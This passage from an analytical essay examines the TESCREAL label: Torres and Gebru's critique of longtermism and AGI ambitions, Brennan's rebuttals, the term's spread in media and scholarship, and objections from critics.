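Torres also fears that people who believe they are saving the world will find everything else trivial. The essay's main quotation comes from Bostrom, who called catastrophes that humanity survives "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In *Existential Risks*, he applies the phrase to events such as the two world wars, the Black Death and AIDS. Torres leaves out the sentence's opening words, "tragic as such events are to the people immediately affected". Bostrom also writes that calling a disaster endurable does not make it "acceptable or not very serious".

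These omissions make Bostrom sound more callous than he was. But he did make the ranking, and he did claim that these disasters have not significantly changed the total amount of human suffering. Torres also gives a more recent example. When Bostrom's racist email came to light in 2023, he complained on his website about "bloodthirsty mosquitoes" distracting him from what was important.

Gebru described how this attitude can affect people who work on AI. She said that Kenyan workers filtered disturbing material for ChatGPT, and that one of them lost his family after five months because of the job's effect on his mental state. She also said that when CNN asked the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton about her concerns, he called them minuscule compared with his own. Yet Gebru places Hinton outside the bundle, so people can evidently dismiss present harms because they expect a larger danger, without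 believing in a posthuman utopia.

### Brennan's replies

Brennan argues that Torres may really be objecting to moral philosophy. Philosophers constantly discuss repugnant cases, such as whether to save one child or ten embryos from a burning building, to find where our principles and intuitions conflict. Most of them still live like everyone else. Brennan admits that Rationalists and effective altruists are unusual because they act on some of their conclusions, and adds that "there, of course, comes the danger". This concedes much of what Torres needs to show, but leaves open which conclusions they act on.

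According to Brennan, people in the movements do not act on arguments about tiny probabilities of enormous gains. Philosophers call these arguments "Pascal's mugging", after a thought experiment in which a mugger promises an absurdly large reward, and usually treat them as paradoxes to solve. Brennan cites a paper on the problem by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. People in the movements use the phrase "getting off the crazy train" for abandoning an argument before it leads to a terrible conclusion. Brennan does so because human judgment is unreliable, so anyone who concludes that a genocide is justified has probably made a mistake.

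This is a good reason, but Brennan concedes that nobody has a principled rule for when to stop following such arguments. Bostrom also used his calculation to argue that reducing existential risk should be a global priority, not to present a paradox. Torres can fairly say that the movement's safety depends on its members' good sense, which Brennan can say they have mostly shown.

Large Effective Altruist funders such as Open Philanthropy divide their money between causes that help people now and causes that mainly help future people, which gives some support to Brennan. Brennan compares this to picking the low apples from many trees instead of stripping one tree bare. Longtermists also have reasons to help the living, since a healthy, educated and peaceful world should handle new dangers better. Both points count against the idea that longtermists ignore present people altogether, but they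 do not show how much more present people would get if longtermists valued the future less.

Brennan then argues that the real disagreement is about facts. Whether someone worries more about AI or climate change depends on whether they think AI could kill everyone within 30 years: "The philosophy doesn't really enter into it." Brennan adds that longtermism can even make climate change more important. Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause extinction at one in a thousand, and Brennan thinks a longtermist who saw no larger threats should seriously consider a temporary ban on airplanes. But the philosophy does matter when the probability is small, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction is much more alarming to someone who counts all the people who would never be born.

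Brennan replies that governments have always accepted some risk of nuclear war in pursuit of other goals, as NATO countries did when they armed Ukraine. Brennan also asks how anyone could enforce the moratorium that Torres supports without some threat of force. This question is hard for Torres to answer, and it weakens the essay's use of Yudkowsky as an example, because any serious international ban would raise the same problem.

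Brennan's harshest charge is that Torres's criticism comes from "a complete rejection of technological progress". The essay contains no such rejection. Brennan relies on other writings, in which Torres argued that technology is far more likely to cause our extinction than to save us from it, and called on humanity "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan also reports that Torres called for an end to economic growth and to attempts to "subjugate and control" nature. If Torres meant this literally, the consequences would be terrible. Brennan notes that only about half of children used to reach the age of 15, compared with 96% today, and that premature babies depend on machines to survive.

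Torres mentions slowing down as well as a complete halt, so "complete rejection" goes too far. Brennan allows that Torres may have overstated their own view. At the live event, Torres said they were a passionate advocate of long-term thinking who cared about climate change and nuclear waste storage, but they rejected the supposed duty to colonize space and create as many people as possible. That position is compatible with wanting ventilators and better solar panels, though Torres did not explain which technologies they would stop. A flaw in Torres's alternative would not show that longtermism is safe.

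### Fear of AI without longtermism

Torres calls longtermism "a major reason" for the doomers' alarm, but Gebru's account suggests that people can become doomers without it. She said that neither Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, had come from the bundle. In her telling, Bengio talked to Max Tegmark, the head of the Future of Life Institute, and "all of a sudden" became a doomer. Hinton had taught Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI. She concludes that the fear spread through personal contact, somewhat like a religion.

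Gebru may be right about how Bengio and Hinton came to worry, but people who learn about a danger from longtermists can believe the forecast and want to stay alive without becoming longtermists themselves. Similar worries have since reached people with no obvious interest in a Silicon Valley utopia. China's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 lists loss of human control over AI among future risks. That concern may have come from the movements Torres describes, but its origin would not show that it is mistaken.

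### The attack on Altman's home

In April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old suspect outside OpenAI's offices, where he was allegedly threatening to kill everyone inside, and prosecutors charged him with 13 felonies, including attempted murder. Religion News Service reported the following month that the suspect had written about violence against technology leaders in an online group opposed to AI. In a January podcast interview, he had called himself an "AI safetyist" and named Yudkowsky as an influence. His parents and lawyer said he had a history of mental illness.

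AI safety campaigners overwhelmingly condemned the attack. Yudkowsky insisted that "only law can prevent extinction", though he also partly blamed accelerationists. Andreessen blamed the doomers, calling them an "apocalypse cult" responsible for its followers' violence. Torres had used the same phrase in 2023, quoting a prominent member of the San Francisco scene, and warned that "lone wolves" might take Yudkowsky's words seriously.

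The attack fits that warning, but one case cannot show how often these ideas lead to violence, or whether this man would have attacked someone else if he had never heard of Yudkowsky. It is even weaker evidence for the argument about utopia. The suspect reportedly feared human extinction, and nothing in the report suggests that he was trying to protect trillions of future people. Any sincere warning that a company may kill everyone could inspire someone to attack it, whether or not the person giving it is a longtermist.

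### What success would mean for humanity

In the essay, Torres mostly described extinction by AGI as something doomers feared, and warned about what the movement might do to living people. By May 2026, Torres was saying that any attempt to build the TESCREAL utopia would end in human extinction. Even in the best case, they told Religion News Service, "our species is sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated".

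Yudkowsky makes a similar prediction for a different reason. He expects disaster because nobody knows how to make a superintelligent AI care about us, though he thinks people could in principle solve this problem. Torres objects to the goal itself, because a world run by posthumans would have no place for humans even if the AI did exactly what its makers wanted.

Some accelerationists have given Torres reason to think so. Effective accelerationists declared on an early website that they had "no affinity for biological humans". But Brennan called Yudkowsky one of the most "anti-death people" they had ever met, and many transhumanists hope to live on as posthumans themselves. Even if an upload would still be the same person, people who chose to remain biological would be in danger, because much more capable beings could take over their work, their land and their power to make decisions.

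## How the term spread and what it came to mean

### Before the essay

Journalists had been using the word TESCREAL for seven weeks when Torres explained it in Truthdig on 15 June 2023. Business Insider used it on 27 April in a profile of Sam Altman, in which Gebru and Torres urged him not to pursue the bundle's ideals. On 10 May the science writer Anjana Ahuja used it in the Financial Times, under the headline "We need to examine the beliefs of today's tech luminaries". Both articles covered much the same subject as the essay, the beliefs of the people building and funding AI.

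Troy's *Understanding TESCREAL*, published in The Washington Spectator on 1 May, gave the word a geopolitical meaning. He took the C to stand for Russian Cosmism, whose thinkers wanted to settle space and, if possible, resurrect the dead. He wrote that one of them, Vladimir Vernadsky, had deeply influenced Vladimir Putin's chief of staff, and that another, the rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, had influenced Elon Musk. He concluded from this that the TESCREAL ideologies are "integral to the Eurasianist worldview". Eurasianism is a Russian political doctrine in which Russia leads a civilization of its own, opposed to the West.

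The essay does not support this reading, because Torres takes cosmism from Goertzel's manifesto. Torres's later encyclopedia entry gives Troy some support, since it names nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism as one of the movement's roots. But that shared root does not mean that Goertzel or MacAskill shares Putin's politics, and Musk had an obvious reason to admire a man who worked out the mathematics of rockets. Troy and Torres also want different things from governments. Troy thought the biggest risk from AI was that alarmists would use fear of it to push through sweeping reforms, whereas Torres, by Brennan's account, supports a moratorium. The essay cites Troy's article as a sign that the word was catching on, without mentioning these differences.

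Andreessen had called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile. The Truthdig essay notes that he also called himself an AI accelerationist there. He later removed "TESCREAList". In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, a later article cross-posted to LessWrong, Torres guesses that Andreessen had realized it was not a compliment. One commenter there suggests that he had known this all along and was trying to reclaim an insult, as a group of Twitter users did by calling themselves "LGBTESCREAL".

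### Billionaires, psychedelics and bias

In December 2023 the novelist Charles Stross brought the term to readers of Scientific American, in an article about billionaires who try to make real the science fiction they grew up on. He argued that the TESCREAL ideologies let a rich man present a personal project, such as colonizing space, as a duty, because neglecting it would put humanity at risk. Torres's essay supports this fairly well, quoting Musk as saying that "we have a duty to maintain the light of consciousness" and attributing the remark to longtermism. But Stross also puts much of the blame on a right-wing reading of science fiction, which the acronym does not include.

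James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replied in January 2024 that it is good for billionaires to dream of a science-fiction future, because they have done a great deal to advance society. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a project is discredited by where its founder got the idea, but it doesn't address Torres's worry about what AGI would do, because people with real technical achievements can still be wrong about that.

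Neşe Devenot applied the term to a subject much further from AI in "TESCREAL hallucinations", which the Journal of Psychedelic Studies published at the end of December 2023. Devenot argues that financial and technology elites are promoting psychedelics as mental health treatments as part of a project that justifies growing inequality, and that the TESCREAL bundle is the "backbone" of their worldview. Part of the evidence is the utopian, almost religious language around psychedelics, which Devenot says had no parallel when companies promoted the earlier generation of antidepressants.

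Torres gives this use almost no support. The essay comes closest to the subject when Torres remarks that some transhumanists have imagined putting "morality-boosting" chemicals in the public water supply. People who sell a drug also have an ordinary reason to exaggerate its benefits, so Devenot's use of the term would need evidence that investors in psychedelics hold the bundle's beliefs, not just that they are rich and make grand claims.

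Writing in Prospect that January, the media scholar Ethan Zuckerman stayed much closer to Torres's essay. He argued that people who count only the goals the movement values can justify projects that worsen racial inequity, algorithmic bias and environmental damage today. His argument restates Torres's warning about neglecting living people, with the harms that Gebru studies as examples. DAIR recommends his article for showing how the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists overshadows more important conversations.

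### The First Monday paper

Gebru and Torres published their paper in April 2024. Its most useful addition is an argument about engineering that does not depend on the seven movements being related.

A company building a system to find tumors in chest X-rays can specify which patients and scanners the system is for, decide how many errors are acceptable, and test whether it meets that standard. Nobody can do this for AGI, because its makers want it to do anything. In their abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, Gebru and Torres write that "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety".

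According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the paper, general systems need datasets so large that their builders often neither document nor understand what is in them. Gebru and Torres also argue that companies can call themselves "AI safety" organizations while releasing unsafe products, because they describe AGI itself as a safety problem. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" rather than general ones.

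This is a strong argument against claims to have shown that a general system is safe, since testers can only sample the things people might do with it. It is weaker as a reason never to build one. People already use general-purpose computers, and employ other people, without listing everything either might do. Testers can also look for particular dangers, such as whether a model will help someone make a weapon, without deciding what the model is for. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than passing a test for one fixed job, because the next user may ask in a way no tester tried.

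Gebru and Torres go further here than Yudkowsky, since they argue that a system meant to do everything is unsafe by its nature.

Torres calls the paper "much-cited", and it has reached researchers well outside the debate about Effective Altruism. In a position paper for a leading machine learning conference, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) cite it among works that question the motives behind claims about AGI. They argue that the field's emphasis on AGI makes it harder to justify pursuing one research goal over another. Hanna, in *The Myth of AGI*, recommends the paper to readers who want to know which social problems talk of AGI hides. Hanna is director of research at Gebru's institute, and Margaret Mitchell, one of Blili-Hamelin's co-authors, used to lead Google's AI ethics team with Gebru. So neither case shows that the idea has convinced people with no connection to its authors.

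Torres has also written a 16,000-word entry on the term for the *Oxford Research Encyclopedia of Science, Technology, and Society*. Religion News Service called it forthcoming in May 2026, but it now has a DOI and a published summary, so it seems to have appeared. An encyclopedia entry is a sign of academic recognition, though here the person who coined the term is also assessing it.

### A name for tech politics

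During 2024, writers increasingly used the word for the politics of rich technologists. In February the journalist Gil Duran wrote in The New Republic that people were using "TESCREAL", "authoritarian technocracy" and "techno-optimism" for a new ideology in the technology industry. His article was about tech investors who wanted a right-wing San Francisco. In August Lorraine Redaud described TESCREAL in Charlie Hebdo as a futurist ideology spreading among Silicon Valley's elites. The same month, Benjamin Svetkey wrote in The Hollywood Reporter that Peter Thiel and other executives who backed Donald Trump wanted to be rid of regulators who were slowing progress toward a "technotopian paradise".

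Torres and Gebru encouraged this use. They have said that Trump's 2024 campaign and second presidency support TESCREAL ideals, especially because he worked closely with Musk. The Canadian broadcaster CBC covered the subject in January 2025, the month Trump returned to office. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, Torres treats "Tech Right", a phrase from the commentator Richard Hanania, as a synonym for TESCREAL.

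The essay is a poor basis for that equation. Of the six people it lists as examples of TESCREALists (Bostrom, Yudkowsky, MacAskill, Musk, Altman and Bankman-Fried), only Musk went on to work for Trump's administration. According to the survey that Bentham's Bulldog cites, most effective altruists lean left. The term may describe the future Musk and Thiel hope for, but it does little to explain whom they support in elections.

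The word's meaning also changed as writers passed it on. In March 2026 a post on the religion site Patheos, *TESCREAL: The Ideology of the Tech Titans*, quoted Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI. Benanti argues that Silicon Valley has drifted toward post-humanism, partly through TESCREAL ideas. Relying on a Wikipedia article, the blogger then wrote that the fear of human extinction ties the seven philosophies together. This is nearly the opposite of the essay's account, in which the philosophies share a hope of utopia and the accelerationists hardly fear extinction.

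Religion News Service had better grounds when it treated TESCREAL as a religion two months later. Torres writes in the essay that twentieth-century atheists who missed the meaning and hope of traditional faith invented a secular religion. It promises a heaven built by humans and resurrection for people who have their bodies frozen, and its god is AGI. Torres grew up evangelical and found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". The humanist chaplain Greg Epstein, whose book *Tech Agnostic* covers the bundle, told the news service that it is more influential than most of the world's religions. The comparison helps explain why believers are so fervent, but it doesn't show that they are wrong about AI, since a forecast that resembles the Last Judgment can still come true.

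### Objections to the label

Three days before the essay appeared, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, writing for a think tank that favors left-wing transhumanism, called TESCREAL a conspiracy theory. They argued that it groups philosophies with mutually exclusive tenets. Torres replies that the two had relied on a handful of social media posts, and that the term describes the ideologies that produced Silicon Valley's worldview. "Conspiracy theory" does seem wrong, since Torres alleges open influence, much of it documented in the movements' own books and essays, rather than a secret plan. But the reply does not refute the objection about conflicting tenets.

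The philosopher Seth Lazar, who works on machine intelligence at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that the concept is "highly polemical" and ignores "many other strands in the history of AI". He said few people have engaged with it seriously because Gebru and Torres attack anyone who disagrees with them on social media. Torres answered that the term is still new and that scholars are using it more and more. Torres also said that whether it is polemical is "in the eye of the beholder", and that people have good reason to be upset about a movement this dangerous and "often racist".

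That deals with tone but not with history, which Torres takes up in *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, challenging Lazar to fully explain the AGI race without mentioning all seven ideologies. Torres has some good evidence. Shane Legg worked for Goertzel and suggested the term "AGI" to him before co-founding DeepMind. Yudkowsky, Kurzweil and Thiel founded the Singularity Summit, a conference series that helped DeepMind get its first money from Thiel.

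But an exhaustive explanation has to mention everything that contributed, including the academics who developed neural networks and the companies that made the chips. Passing Torres's test therefore shows that the movements played some part, not that they mattered most. Lazar can also point to an obvious strand, since researchers were already hoping to build machines with general, human-like intelligence in the 1950s, three decades before the Extropians.

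*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind talk of AGI, gives a related warning. It lists Gebru and Torres among skeptics who risk treating AGI as "more homogenous and congruent than it actually is". It argues that people understand AGI differently because they disagree about what intelligence in a machine would be. This criticism is only partly fair to the First Monday paper. Globaia's digest of that paper sets out four conflicting definitions of AGI, and the paper's engineering argument depends on the lack of an agreed one. The criticism applies more strongly to the essay, in which Torres treats AGI as a single project leading to a single utopia.

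The New Zealand writer Danyl McLauchlan said on Radio New Zealand in July 2024 that some people in these groups do want to engineer superhumans. But he said that effective altruists mostly care about helping poor people, and that it amazes them when critics make them part of a sinister eugenics plot. Torres has since conceded much of this. In *Skeptical of the TESCREAL Acronym?*, they write that a TESCREAList must believe we ought to create a posthuman species, and that they would not count some effective altruists as TESCREALists. They add that Gebru may not share this definition. Torres still includes Effective Altruism in the acronym because longtermism grew out of it and makes no sense without it.

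The new definition is clearer than either of the two in the essay, and it would exclude someone who only buys malaria nets. But it also makes the acronym harder to justify. If a TESCREAList is anyone who wants to create posthumans, "transhumanist" would do nearly as well, as one commenter points out. Torres rejects "posthumanist", another reader's suggestion, because academics already use it for something different, but gives no such reason against "transhumanist". The longer word adds a history of how the ideologies are related, and an accusation. Torres admits that calling it a term of abuse "isn't entirely inaccurate", since they and Gebru introduced it for people they consider racist, sexist and dangerous.

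Torres also claims, without citing a survey, that nearly everyone in Silicon Valley is a transhumanist. A commenter, who doesn't cite one either, guesses that 5 to 10% of adults there are, and under 20% of people who work for technology companies.

On the Effective Altruism Forum, *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* applies Torres's method to TESCREAL's critics. It groups their views under an acronym, "R9PRESENTATIONALism", and traces their rhetoric about millenarian hopes to theological and ideological disputes of the early and mid-twentieth century, with roots in polemics against Calvinism. Readers disagreed about whether the post was satire or intellectual history. The acronym is plainly a joke, but the history seems to be sincere, since the author promised fuller sources in later posts. The parody supports Bentham's Bulldog's point that tracing where ideas came from proves little,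 but it does not rebut the evidence that the movements overlapped.
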